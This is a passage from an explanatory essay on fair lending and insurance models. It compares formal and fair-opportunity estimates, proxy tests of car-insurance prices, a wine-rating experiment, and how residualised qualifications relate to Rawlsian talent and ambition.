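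Ghili and colleagues note that their guarantees require a *separable* model, in which everything except the sensitive attribute combines into a single score that ranks people in the same order in every group. Linear models meet this condition, but a model in which a long employment history helps men and hurts women does not. In that model, masking everyone as a man would put some pairs of women in the wrong order.

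They measured how often this happens by comparing each model's ranking of people within a group to that of the most accurate model that uses all the features. On American records of whether people earned over $50,000, a linear classifier that omitted sex reversed 1.6 per cent of the pairs, and train then mask reversed none, as the theory guarantees. With a neural network, which need not be separable, omitting sex reversed 8.3 per cent and train then mask reversed 5.8 per cent.

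### The cost in accuracy

An obvious objection is that the formal estimate is deliberately less accurate than it could be. The blind model gives the most accurate predictions possible from education alone, so any other estimate based on education must do worse. The formal estimate predicts 273 defaults among borrowers with low education, when there were 285, and 62 among those with high education, when there were 50. If the bank bases its interest rates on these figures, it undercharges the first group and overcharges the second. A competitor with a blind model could then lure away the highly educated borrowers.

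The formal estimate loses little accuracy in this example. The mean squared error is 0.1934 for the blind model and 0.1940 for the formal estimate, compared with 0.2228 if the bank predicts the overall default rate for everyone. The formal estimate therefore keeps about 98 per cent of the blind model's improvement. Ghili and colleagues found similarly small losses in real data. On the income records, their linear classifier was right 82.5 per cent of the time with sex included, 82.4 per cent with sex omitted and 82.3 per cent with train then mask. A model that always predicts a low income is right 75.6 per cent of the time, so these differences are less trivial than they look. But train then mask cut the gap between the shares of men and women classed as high earners from 17.0 percentage points to 9.2, whereas omitting sex cut it only to 16.3.

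A regulator might instead ban every qualification associated with race, but this would usually reduce predictive accuracy more. Pope and Sydnor recommend their method partly because it predicts better than a model without the contested variables. In the loan example, a bank that couldn't use education would make the same prediction for everybody.

Another reply does not depend on the size of the loss. The blind model is more accurate than the formal estimate only because it uses education as a clue to people's group. Anyone who thinks this extra accuracy justifies the blind model should also want the full model, which uses the group openly and is even more accurate, with an error of 0.1915. It is hard to see why penalizing people for probably belonging to s− would be acceptable if penalizing them for belonging to it is wrong.

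The objection has more force if the group's coefficient reflects real merit that the bank has not recorded. Johnson and colleagues assume that with full information the sensitive attribute would not matter. For example, members of s− might default more often because they can expect lower incomes during the loan, which is a legitimate concern for a lender. The formal estimate discards this information along with the prejudice. As with the sorting of qualifications, the bank's records cannot settle whether Johnson and colleagues' assumption is true. In *Impartial Predictive Modeling and the Use of Proxy Variables*, the 2022 revision of their paper, Johnson, Foster and Stine accept that fairness can be defined precisely only when all the relevant features have been observed. The best response is to record more of what matters about each applicant, since a group average is a poor substitute for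 an individual's income.

### Why the gap that remains counts as legitimate

The formal estimate still predicts a higher average risk of default in s− (about 0.40) than in s+ (about 0.255). The gap is about 0.15, against 0.17 under the blind model and 0.25 in the actual defaults. It arises because 82 per cent of s− have low education, compared with 33 per cent of s+. Multiplying that difference by the 30 percentage points that low education adds to predicted risk gives the gap.

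The formal estimate counts this gap as a difference in merit. Equally educated applicants get equal estimates, and education has only the weight it has within each group. This satisfies formal equality of opportunity but not Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. In Williams's warrior society, for example, a formal estimate would give strength exactly the right weight, and the poor would still fail.

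Johnson and colleagues suggest that education may need to be treated differently in Finland, where children can expect similar access to it wherever they grow up, than in the United States, where schools differ greatly in quality. They also say that a private bank would likely argue that it did not create the unequal schools and cannot change them. This is a fair point about who should pay for the remedy, but it does not show that applicants had equal opportunities. A fair-opportunity estimate, which discounts the difference in education between the groups, would close the gap completely.

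The remaining gap is unobjectionable for some qualifications. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, construct a case in which expected claims depend only on one permitted feature, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute. The blind price contains no guess about the group to remove, so it is identical to the discrimination-free price. It still violates statistical parity, because its average varies with the protected attribute. Another insurer could charge the same price and satisfy statistical parity if its customers did not show this correlation.

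The price in this example also fails equality of odds and predictive parity. Failing predictive parity is less serious than it sounds, because Lindholm and colleagues require the entire distribution of claims to match across groups among customers who pay the same price. The average claim does match, but the spread around it differs because the protected attribute is strongly correlated with a second feature that makes claims more variable.

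### Testing prices for proxies

An auditor can also use the omitted-variable identity to check someone else's model, by estimating the coefficient on a qualification with and without the sensitive attribute and seeing how far it moves. Tschantz traces the idea back at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission, which used it to explain how a permitted variable can act as a proxy for race or income. In the loan data, adding the group to the model moves the coefficient on education from −0.35 to −0.30, a shift of 14 per cent.

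In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) applied the test to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The quotes were all for the same hypothetical driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a clean record, at addresses across 923 zip codes. They regressed the quotes on the state's figures for average accident losses in each area, with an adjustment for Chicago. They then added an indicator for areas where at least half the residents were not white, and measured how much the coefficient on accident losses changed. They flagged an insurer if the change was statistically significant and larger than 10 per cent.

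Their main contribution is a corrected test of whether the shift between the two coefficients is significant. The usual formula adds the coefficients' uncertainties as if they came from independent samples. But both come from the same quotes, so a chance feature of the data that raises one will generally raise the other, and most of the error cancels when the auditor subtracts them. Correcting for this reduced the standard error by 92 per cent on average. The shift was not significant at any of the 34 insurers under the usual formula, but it was significant at all of them under the corrected one, and 16 also passed the 10 per cent threshold. At Farmers Automobile, for instance, the coefficient moved by 22 per cent, which was about 1 standard error under the usual formula and more than 12 under the corrected one.

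Huang and Hooker also found that every insurer charged $34 to $158 more a year in the mostly non-white areas than in white areas with comparable losses. They present the results as an illustration, not a judgment of any company. The loss figures date from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017, and the insurers may have had approved reasons for their prices that the data do not include.

Under the identity, the shift equals the coefficient on the non-white indicator multiplied by that indicator's slope on accident losses, with the adjustment for Chicago in both regressions. The shift therefore appears whenever non-white areas pay more than other areas at the same level of losses and also have different losses. An insurer could produce that pattern by adding a separate charge for certain territories, without using the state's loss figures. A flag is good evidence that race and price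 are connected, but it doesn't identify the variable in the insurer's formula that connects them.

Tschantz adds that the test can misidentify the proxy when two features predict the outcome equally well. Some fitting methods, particularly those that penalise large coefficients, then split the weight between the two, so each looks like a proxy for the other. An auditor has to know something about how the features arose to decide which is the proxy.

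## Estimates that treat qualifications as products of unequal opportunity

The formal estimate puts the average risk of s− 14.5 percentage points above that of s+, because fewer members of s− have high education. Anyone who blames unequal schools for the difference in education will want to remove this gap in risk too. Johnson and colleagues do so with a model that treats every qualification as affected by unequal opportunity, which they present as a version of Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. Under this model, people get credit for exceeding their own group's average, but not for the average itself. The result is the *fair-opportunity estimate*.

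### How to calculate the estimate

Education is now a suspect qualification, so write it as w, with 1 for high and 0 for low. The bank first predicts education from the group:

w = λ + Λs + r.

The residual r is the part of a borrower's education that their group does not predict, and *residualising* means replacing w with r. With two groups, the best-fitting line passes through both group averages, so r is a borrower's education minus their group's average. That average is the share with high education, which is 100 of 550 in s− (0.182) and 300 of 450 in s+ (0.667).

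The bank then fits the full regression of default on group and education, as it did for the formal estimate, and again finds a coefficient of −0.30 on education. Finally it predicts from the intercept and the residual alone:

estimate = 0.335 − 0.30r.

The intercept is the overall default rate if the bank first centres its features by subtracting their averages. A member of s− with low education has a residual of 0 − 0.182 = −0.182, so the estimate is 0.335 + 0.30 × 0.182 = 0.39.

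| Education | Group | Actual default rate | Formal estimate | Residual education | Fair-opportunity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | s− | 0.50 | 0.455 | −0.182 | 0.39 |
| Low | s+ | 0.40 | 0.455 | −0.667 | 0.535 |
| High | s− | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.818 | 0.09 |
| High | s+ | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.235 |

Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the residuals cancel out within each group. Both groups therefore have an average estimate of 0.335. The same holds for any number of suspect qualifications. With two sensitive attributes, such as race and sex, the method equalises the averages between races and between sexes, but the averages for black women and white women, for example, may still differ. The bank can fix this by adding the combination of race and sex as a further sensitive attribute.

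Software for the residual step is now widely available. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standard descriptions of bias-reduction methods, includes the Correlation Remover from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn and recommends it mainly for linear and closely related models. As *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) explains, the tool regresses each feature on the centred sensitive attribute and keeps the residuals. A linear regression on these residuals gives the same coefficients as the full regression, even without the sensitive attribute, because the residuals are uncorrelated with that attribute and leaving it out causes no omitted-variable bias.

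The advice is limited to linear models because residualising removes the correlation with the group but can leave all the information about it. The four residuals in the loan table are all different, so anyone who knows a borrower's residual also knows the borrower's group. A decision tree, which can make a separate prediction for each value, would turn the residuals back into the actual default rates of 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10.

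### Why the advantaged group looks riskier

Members of s+ default 10 points less often than members of s− with the same education, but the fair-opportunity estimate puts their risk 14.5 points higher. This estimate is 6.5 points lower than the formal estimate for everyone in s− and 8 points higher for everyone in s+, which exactly closes the gap between the two groups' average estimates.

The 6.5 points come from education. Some 40 per cent of all borrowers have high education, compared with only 18.2 per cent of s−, and multiplying the difference by 0.30 gives 0.065. Leaving the group out of the regression, as the blind model does, raises the estimated risk of low-education borrowers by another 2 points. Johnson and colleagues call the sum of these two amounts "uninformative" redlining, because they assume that a group's average on a suspect qualification provides no legitimate information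 about its members.

Johnson and colleagues admit that the estimates look counter-intuitive and even seem to discriminate against s+. To accept them, one has to believe that the groups differ in average education because society treats them differently. On that view, a member of s− with high education has reached a level that fewer than one in five of the group reach, compared with two thirds of s+. They compare this to university admissions. Average SAT scores differ by more than 17 per cent between the best and worst American states, partly because of school budgets and test preparation, so some universities compare applicants with others from their own region.

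The model also depends on the assumption that a suspect qualification has no direct effect on the outcome and only stands in for information that the bank lacks. This is plausible for an address, which may indicate schooling or income but does not itself make anyone repay a loan. It is less plausible for education, which can itself lead to a better-paid job. If it does, the estimates are poor forecasts. They imply about 9 defaults among the 100 highly educated members of s−, where 20 occurred, and about 70 among the 300 highly educated members of s+, where 30 occurred.

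A defender can reply that the estimate is meant to measure merit under fair opportunity and was never a forecast of repayment under existing conditions. That is a reasonable reply, but it means that the loan records can no longer confirm the estimate. (Whether the residual measures talent is a separate question.)

The model also gives everyone in a group the same correction. A member of s− with rich parents gets the full 6.5 points, and a poor member of s+ who left school early is rated the worst risk of all, at 0.535. Johnson and colleagues accept that the correction is only approximate when some members of s+ had no advantage or some members of s− had no disadvantage. They write that the ideal sensitive attribute would be exactly whatever accounts for differences in the opportunity to acquire merit, which they consider closer to Rawls. This is an important limit on their claim to have captured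 his theory, because a model that uses race as its only sensitive attribute equalises the averages of races, while Rawls wanted to equalise the prospects of children from different classes.

Unlike the formal estimate, the fair-opportunity estimate requires the bank to know each new applicant's group. Two applicants with identical records get different estimates if one belongs to s− and the other to s+, which a critic would call disparate treatment. Johnson and colleagues want a definition of fairness that leaves room for affirmative action, and they see sorting qualifications into legitimate and suspect as a way to make its assumptions explicit.

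In their 2022 revision, Johnson and colleagues define fairness precisely only for complete records, and treat regression on incomplete records as a conservative way to estimate a fair model. With complete records, neither race nor address would help to predict repayment, so the bank could ignore both. With incomplete records, differences between neighbourhoods reflect race as well as real differences in, say, income, and residualising discards both. The estimate therefore errs on the side of preventing redlining, but may discard real information about merit. Even with complete records, the bank would have to decide whether income was itself a product of unequal opportunity.

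### The cost in accuracy and who pays it

Johnson and colleagues measure accuracy by the square root of the total squared error over the 1,000 loans. This is 13.84 for the full model, 14.37 for the fair-opportunity estimate and 14.93 if the bank ignores all qualifications and predicts the overall default rate for everyone. The corresponding root-mean-square errors per loan are 0.438, 0.454 and 0.472. The fair-opportunity estimate achieves about 56 per cent of the blind model's reduction in squared error relative to that single prediction, while the formal estimate achieves 98 per cent.

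A bank that must give both groups the same average prediction would still prefer the fair-opportunity estimate to a single prediction for everybody, because the single prediction ignores merit. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, describe the estimate as the linear model with the smallest squared error among those whose predictions are uncorrelated with the protected attribute, so the bank cannot do better with another linear formula that meets its requirement.

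*A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML* (2022) objects that predicting from residuals alone may lose too much accuracy, and discusses methods that let the user choose how much influence the sensitive attribute keeps. In *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025) show that under their assumptions the best compromise is a weighted average of the full model and a fully corrected one. An equal mix of the two keeps a quarter of the full model's unfairness, because they measure unfairness in squared units.

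A follower of Rawls who blames unequal schools for only half of the difference in education might reasonably accept a compromise. But mixing in the full model also restores half of the direct penalty for belonging to s−, which even formal equality of opportunity forbids. It would be better to mix the fair-opportunity estimate with the formal one, since they differ only in how they treat the groups' average education. One of the open problems Johnson and colleagues list is how to place features between legitimate and suspect.

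They also propose a way to price fairness. A state-owned bank might set interest rates using the fair-opportunity estimate, while a private bank would use the formal one. The government could pay a private bank to adopt the state bank's rates, with the payment equal to the expected difference in profit, calculated with the private bank's estimates.

In the loan data this price could be zero. Both estimates predict 335 defaults in total, so a bank that charges each borrower in proportion to predicted risk collects the same amount either way, provided everyone still borrows. But members of s+ pay for about 151 defaults instead of 115, and members of s− for 184 instead of 220. The policy starts to cost the bank money when members of s+ find a cheaper lender.

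### Equal averages and unequal approvals

Equal average estimates do not guarantee equal access to loans. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with an estimated risk below 0.25. Under the fair-opportunity estimate, it approves everyone with high education and nobody else, or 18 per cent of s− and 67 per cent of s+. It would approve the same people under the formal estimate. With a limit of 0.40, the bank would approve all of s− but only 67 per cent of s+ under the fair-opportunity estimate. Depending on the limit, the correction can therefore leave approvals unchanged or reverse which group is approved more often.

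Tierny and colleagues distinguish weak demographic parity, which requires equal average predictions across groups, from strong demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of predictions in every group. To achieve the strong form, they divide each person's deviation from the group average by the spread of predictions within the group, then multiply it by a common spread. This works exactly if the features follow a bell curve in each group, but it does not work for the loans because education has only two levels. The rescaled estimates would be about 0.395 and 0.065 in s−, and 0.515 and 0.245 in s+, so a limit of 0.25 would again select the same people.

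Agarwal and colleagues developed algorithms that limit differences between the groups' whole distributions, and compared them with the fair-opportunity estimate. They predicted the grades of American law students, with race as the protected attribute, and violent crime in the same 1,994 communities that Heidari and colleagues used. Their algorithms achieved better combinations of accuracy and parity than the fair-opportunity estimate. This result is good evidence that zero correlation is a weak guarantee, but they measured parity by the largest difference between distributions, which the fair-opportunity estimate is not designed to reduce.

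### Mixing legitimate and suspect qualifications

In some settings, it would make no sense to treat every qualification as a product of unequal opportunity. *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* (2022) applies the formal estimate to the losses that the US Federal Reserve forecasts for banks in a hypothetical crisis. The sensitive attribute is the bank's identity, and the features of its loan portfolio are legitimate. If the regulator residualised the portfolios instead, every bank would have the same average forecast, even one that had chosen to make much riskier loans.

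Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes. A bank might accept education as legitimate but suspect an applicant's neighbourhood. For such cases Johnson and colleagues fit a model with all three kinds of feature,

Y = β₀ + βₛs + βₓx + β_w w + e,

and a second model that predicts the suspect qualification from the other two:

w = λ₀ + Λₛs + Λₓx + r.

The estimate then removes only the part of w that goes with the group when x is held fixed:

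estimate = β₀ + βₓx + β_w(w − Λₛs).

Suppose a neighbourhood's rating is 50, plus 20 if the resident has high education and minus 10 if the resident belongs to s−. Given the groups' levels of education, the average rating is 43.6 in s− and 63.3 in s+, a difference of 19.7 points. The method removes 10 of these points but keeps the other 9.7 because they arise from a difference in education that the bank has accepted as legitimate.

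Johnson and colleagues also describe a shortcut, which residualises w on s alone and treats the result as legitimate. They present it as another way to construct the same estimate, but in this example it would remove all 19.7 points. The two procedures agree only if the legitimate qualifications do not vary with the group, or do not help to predict the suspect ones once the group is known. When they differ, a bank has to choose between them, and only the longer one satisfies the paper's definition of an impartial estimate.

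Under the longer procedure, adding suspect qualifications never changes the gap between the groups' averages. By the omitted-variable identity, βₓ + β_wΛₓ is the coefficient education would have in a model without the neighbourhood. If education is legitimate, the gap therefore stays at 14.5 points however many suspect qualifications the bank adds. They only help it distinguish between members of the same group. The size of the gap depends entirely on which qualifications count as legitimate.

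### Correcting a score from an unknown model

Many lenders buy their scores from companies that do not reveal how they calculate them. Johnson and colleagues point out that a lender can treat such a score as another suspect qualification, one that may be informative but that nobody can be sure is impartial. To do this, the lender needs past borrowers' scores, groups and outcomes, but not the formula.

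Suppose the company secretly uses the blind model, which scores low education at 0.475 and high education at 0.125. The average score is 0.411 in s− and 0.242 in s+. When the bank regresses default on group and score, the coefficient on the score is 0.857, because the blind model exaggerates the effect of education. A member of s− with low education then has a corrected estimate of

0.335 + 0.857 × (0.475 − 0.411) = 0.39,

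the same as before. If the company had used the full model, with race included, the bank would again arrive at 0.39. The correction can therefore undo both direct discrimination and redlining without any access to the formula.

The example favours the method because the scores differ only by education and group. A more complex score might rank people unfairly within a group, for instance by penalising members of s− who live in certain streets, and subtracting the group's average would not change that ranking.

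### The wine experiment

Johnson and colleagues tested their estimates on about 6,500 wine ratings from 0 to 10, a quarter of them for red wines. Wine type was the sensitive attribute, and the qualifications were ten measurements such as acidity, sugar and pH. White wines scored 0.24 points higher on average.

The design came from Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013), who had studied how to keep an attribute such as gender from biasing a linear regression. Johnson and colleagues raised the ratings of a random 70 per cent of the white wines by one point, which increased the average gap to 0.94. They trained each model on the altered ratings and tested it on wines left out of training, using both the altered and the original ratings. They used linear regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They corrected the random forest's predictions as they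 would any score from an unknown model.

| Model | Error on altered ratings | Error on original ratings | Predicted gap, white minus red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Linear, formal | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Linear, fair-opportunity | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Random forest, ordinary | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Random forest, formal | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Random forest, fair-opportunity | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
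| Calders and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, in rating points. Both corrections made the predictions less accurate on the altered ratings but more accurate on the original ones. Predicting the average altered rating for every wine gave an error of 1.02 on the original ratings. All the errors on the original ratings are inflated, because the alteration raised the average rating by about half a point and none of the models corrects for this.

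The method of Calders and colleagues sorts wines into five bins by their estimated probability of being white, then removes the average difference between reds and whites within each bin. A wine's chemistry predicts its type almost perfectly, so most bins contained nearly all reds or nearly all whites, with few wines of the other type for comparison. Johnson and colleagues' corrected random forest beat this method easily, but much of its advantage came from using a random forest. The linear models had errors of 0.91 and 0.92 on the original ratings.

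The fair-opportunity estimate's narrow advantage in accuracy over the formal one is also doubtful. On the original ratings, the error in the formal estimate comes from omitting the coefficient on wine type, and the error in the fair-opportunity estimate comes from omitting the whole average gap of 0.24. Johnson and colleagues report that white wines score 0.14 lower than red wines with the same chemistry. This would imply a formal gap of 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38, not the 0.60 they report, and the formal estimate should have been slightly more accurate.

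The success of both corrections follows almost directly from the design. A random bonus for white wines is unrelated to their chemistry, so it raises the regression coefficient on wine type by 0.7 and hardly changes the others. Both estimates then discard that coefficient. Johnson and colleagues call this result trivial, although they say that earlier work had overlooked it. If a prejudiced judge had raised the scores of only the sweet white wines, the coefficient on sugar would have changed too, and discarding the coefficient on wine type would have left some of the bias.

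The experiment also tests a different injustice from the one the fair-opportunity estimate is meant to correct. Johnson and colleagues altered the ratings but left the acidity and sugar unchanged. In Williams's warrior society, the examiners rate everyone accurately, but hunger has already weakened the poor candidates. To test the estimate on that problem, researchers would need data in which unequal opportunity had changed the qualifications themselves, and some record of what those qualifications would have been under equal opportunity.

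## When an adjusted qualification measures talent and ambition

No such record exists for real applicants, so the case for the fair-opportunity estimate depends on an argument about where qualifications come from. If talent and unequal opportunity combine in the right way to produce a qualification, subtracting the group's average removes the effect of opportunity and leaves the talent.

### From the residual to talent

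Suppose that a test score w follows the formula

w = a + bs + ct.

Here s is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and b is the effect of the group's worse schooling on the score, a negative number. Talent and ambition, combined into one number, are t, and each unit of t adds c points. Suppose also that t has the same average, τ, in both groups. A group's average score is then a + bs + cτ, and the residual is

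r = w − (a + bs + cτ) = c(t − τ).

The effect of schooling cancels out. With a = 50, b = −20, c = 10 and τ = 3, the groups average 80 and 60 points. An applicant with t = 4 scores 90 in the advantaged group and 70 in the disadvantaged one, 10 points above the group's average in both cases. An actual score also includes luck on the day, which stays in the residual. The fair-opportunity estimate uses the score only through r, so people with the same talent and ambition get the same estimate whatever their group. Rawls requires the same of their prospects in life.

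Education in the loan data takes only two values, so it cannot follow this formula exactly. But a similar result holds if t has the same distribution in both groups and, within each group, the people with the most talent and ambition get high education. The 18.2 per cent of s− with high education are then the top 18.2 per cent of their group in talent and ambition, and their average percentile is 90.9. The other percentiles are calculated in the same way.

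| Education | Group | Average percentile | Distance from the 50th | Residual education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | s− | 90.9 | +40.9 | 0.818 |
| High | s+ | 66.7 | +16.7 | 0.333 |
| Low | s− | 40.9 | −9.1 | −0.182 |
| Low | s+ | 16.7 | −33.3 | −0.667 |

Each residual is exactly twice the distance from the 50th percentile, written as a fraction. This explains why the fair-opportunity estimate is so low for members of s+ with low education. Two thirds of their group got more education, so on these assumptions they are the bottom third of the group in talent and ambition.

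### Equal talent in every group

The derivation requires average talent to be equal across groups, but Rawls's principle does not. The principle compares individuals, so it could hold in a society where one class was more gifted on average. Rawls supposes only "that there is a distribution of native endowments" in a passage from his 2001 restatement, quoted by the philosopher Paul Gomberg. A statistician needs the stronger assumption because there are no records of individuals' talent.

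Liu and colleagues call it "extremely plausible (and perhaps morally obligatory)" to assume that talent is independent of features such as race and gender. If the assumption is plausible, the residual probably measures talent. A moral obligation to make the assumption may require a bank to act as though the groups were equally talented, but it is not evidence that they are.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, draw the same distinction between the traits a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's perseverance, and what a university can observe, such as the applicant's score on a survey about perseverance. Since nobody observes the traits directly, any method of fair selection needs an assumption about them. Under "what you see is what you get", the records reflect the traits with very little distortion. Under "we're all equal",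 the traits have nearly the same distribution in every group, so a large gap in the records must have another cause. Friedler and colleagues allow the second assumption to mean either that the groups really are equal, or that a university should treat them as equal because any difference comes from things outside the applicants' control, such as the local school. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but the residual measures talent only under the first.

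*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) defines the two assumptions using a true quantity Y′, a recorded quantity Y and a group Z. "What you see is what you get" means that Y′ = Y, and "we're all equal" means that Y′ is statistically independent of Z. The paper uses reoffending as an example. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same crimes, recorded reoffending will differ between groups even if actual reoffending is the same.

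The formal estimate fits the first of these assumptions because it uses education as recorded. The fair-opportunity estimate fits "we're all equal", although it requires only equal averages.

We cannot tell from the records which assumption is true, just as we cannot tell from them which qualifications are legitimate and which are suspect. The 20-point gap in the test example could come from schooling, from a two-unit difference in average talent, or from both. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that the SAT's verbal questions function differently for African American test-takers, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. This is a reason to think that b is not zero, but it does not show that b accounts for the whole gap.

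If average talent does differ, the correction penalises people for belonging to the more talented group. Suppose the averages are 3 in one group and 2 in the other. An applicant with t = 3 then gets no credit in the first group and 10 points in the second. Friedler and colleagues prove more generally that equalising the groups' results avoids discrimination if the groups are equal in the relevant traits, and discriminates against the more able group if they are not.

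The assumption is weaker for social class, Rawls's own subject, than for race or sex. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a society in which members of the advantaged class have more native talent and have children almost exclusively with one another, so the difference passes down the generations. It is unclear what fair equality of opportunity implies there, because class affects which children are born to whom but does not hold back any child who exists. The entry also considers poor women who cannot afford adequate food during pregnancy, which may reduce their children's native talent. Rawls's phrase "native endowments" does not specify whether talent should be measured at conception or at birth. A modeller who measures it at birth would find a real difference between the classes, while one who measures it at conception would count the same difference as unequal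 opportunity.

Treating talent as a single number is also a problem. The 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an imaginary society of two people, Smith and Jones, that can afford only one kind of school. Jones would earn more than Smith if the schooling were intensive, and less if it were relaxed. Neither is more talented in general. A residual shows how well somebody responded to the schooling they had, so if two groups attend different kinds of school, their residuals may measure different talents.

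### Ambition and the family

Ambition is harder to handle than talent because few people believe that groups with different upbringings are equally ambitious. Suppose that 5 of the 20 points in the test example arise because parents in the advantaged group care more about education, so their children study longer. Residualising removes all 20 points, but an admissions office should remove only 15 if the extra studying is a fair reason for a higher score.

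There is a good case for counting ambition. Rawls lets willingness to use one's talents affect prospects, even though he grants that this willingness depends on family and social circumstances. According to the 2002 encyclopedia entry, parents in a society with fair equality of opportunity could still pass on advantages through their genes and through an upbringing that instils ambition. Johnson and colleagues say that differences in education appear legitimate when some communities teach their children to value education more. They add that anyone who wants to ignore such differences must ask whether equal treatment of groups takes priority over parents' rights to raise their children, a question they trace to the philosophers Richard Arneson, Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift.

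The appeal to parents' rights has less force against a statistical correction than against government interference in the home, because residualising a test score doesn't stop parents from reading to their children. Parents may still complain that the correction cancels part of their effort, but their right to raise their children as they see fit does not obviously include a right to have the results count in a competition with other people's children.

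The objection to counting ambition is that upbringing can unfairly reduce it. In the encyclopedia's example, Sally works hard at school and gets into a selective college, while the equally talented Samantha does not bother and fails to get in. This seems fair. But suppose a society raises its boys to be ambitious and its girls not to be. Ben and Sam become doctors and lawyers, while the equally talented Sally and Samantha become housewives and shop assistants. Rawls's wording of the principle permits this result because the women are less willing to use their talents. The entry suggests amending the principle so that it is violated if prejudiced or discriminatory upbringing has reduced someone's ambition.

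The amendment would make residualising right for Sally and Samantha, since the difference in average ambition between the sexes would count as unequal opportunity. It would still not cover parents who simply care less about education or, apparently, parents who expect little for their children because people like them have seldom been rewarded for trying.

*Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how such expectations can matter. In the model, two groups with the same distribution of ability compete for a limited number of places. Candidates can raise their scores through effort, and the institution takes the highest scores without regard to group. The groups differ only in that members of the disadvantaged group expect to gain less from a place, perhaps because of pay gaps (American women earned 83.1 per cent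 of what men earned in 2021) or because AI tools give them lower salary recommendations.

With a very large number of candidates, each one makes just enough effort to reach the winning score if the place is worth that effort to them, and otherwise makes none. Celis and colleagues consider a case with equal-sized groups, places for 1 candidate in 10, no differences in initial ability, and valuations spread evenly from zero to a maximum. If the disadvantaged group values a place 10 per cent less, their formulas imply that 14.7 per cent of the advantaged group win places, compared with 5.3 per cent of the disadvantaged group. If it values a place at less than 80 per cent of what the other group does, none of its members compete. A common test for adverse impact in hiring is whether one group's success rate is at least 80 per cent of the other's. To meet that standard, the disadvantaged group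 must value a place at least 97.6 per cent as highly as the advantaged group does.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that valuations have a maximum. Celis and colleagues also consider a Pareto distribution, in which a few people want a place very badly. Under that distribution, a group that values places 20 per cent less would succeed at 64 per cent of the other group's rate, compared with zero when valuations are spread evenly. The model proves that low expectations can produce large differences in effort under an impartial rule, but it does not measure how often this happens.

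Residualising equalises the two groups' average scores, but it cannot identify the disadvantaged people who would have competed if they had expected a fair reward. Suppose a fifth of the advantaged group competes and nobody in the disadvantaged group does. Everyone in the disadvantaged group then has the same score, and so a residual of zero. The estimate ranks them all below the advantaged people who competed and above those who did not.

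Ambition can also be higher in the disadvantaged group. Celis and colleagues note that disadvantaged people may gain more from a loan or a university place because they have fewer alternatives. If they work harder as a result, residualising subtracts the extra work as part of the group's average, and they lose the credit for it. A follower of Rawls should find this harder to accept than the loss of credit for an ambitious upbringing, since these applicants made the effort despite their circumstances.

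### When disadvantage grows with talent

The formula for w assumes that bad schooling costs everyone in the group the same number of points. But a school without advanced classes probably does most harm to its best pupils. Suppose that scores are

w = 10 + 4t in the advantaged group

w = 6 + 2t in the disadvantaged group,

and that t averages 3 in both. The average scores are 22 and 12. Two people with t = 4 score 26 and 14, so they get credit of 4 and 2 although they are equally talented. Bad schooling cost the disadvantaged one 12 points, and the correction returns only the average loss of 10. At t = 2 the loss is 8 points, so the correction returns too much. The fair-opportunity estimate therefore does least for gifted people from the disadvantaged group, who are the people Rawls's principle most obviously protects.

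One repair is to divide each residual by the standard deviation of scores in the group, a measure of how widely they spread. If talent varies equally in both groups, the advantaged group's scores spread twice as widely, and dividing gives both applicants the same credit. Tierny and colleagues rescale a model's predictions this way to achieve strong demographic parity. Unequal spreads in the records are also a sign that the simpler correction may be wrong, although luck can widen the spread too.

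Another fix is to replace the score with the person's rank within their group. This works even if the relationship between talent and scores isn't linear, as long as more talent always brings a higher score. But it needs the stronger assumption that the whole distribution of t is the same in each group, as "we're all equal" requires. The original derivation needed only equal averages, and dividing by the spread needs equal averages and equal spreads.

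Ranking people within groups is Roemer's method, but in his theory the rank itself justifies a person's prospects. For a follower of Rawls, the rank is only evidence of a person's talent and ambition. If circumstances affect ambition, the rank still measures what Roemer wants but not what Rawls's wording requires. Ranking within groups therefore serves Rawls's purpose only when the groups are alike in talent and ambition.

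Texas uses ranks in this way. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the state guarantees a place at its publicly funded universities to every student who graduates in the top tenth of their high school class. A student from a badly funded school competes only with others who had the same teachers. The rule does not mention race, and it promotes racial diversity only because the high schools are segregated. It is less reliable as a measure of talent where schools choose their pupils, because a student in the second tenth of a school that admits by examination may be more gifted than the best student at a nearby school.

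### Group averages and individual hardship

Texas compares students by school, but the loan model uses a much broader group. Barocas and colleagues describe a view of equal opportunity in which an institution should assess people as they would have been with comparable past opportunities. But a group average describes a typical member's opportunities, which may differ greatly from the applicant's.

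Suppose that hardship in childhood costs 20 points on the test, and that it affects 80 per cent of the disadvantaged group and 20 per cent of the advantaged group. Hardship then lowers the group averages by 16 and 4 points, so residualising on the group raises every member of the disadvantaged group by 12 points relative to the other. The results for pairs of equally talented people, one from each group, are mixed:

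| Disadvantaged group's member | Advantaged group's member | Share of pairs | Gap in scores | Gap in residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship | No hardship | 64% | 20 | 8 |
| Hardship | Hardship | 16% | 0 | 12 |
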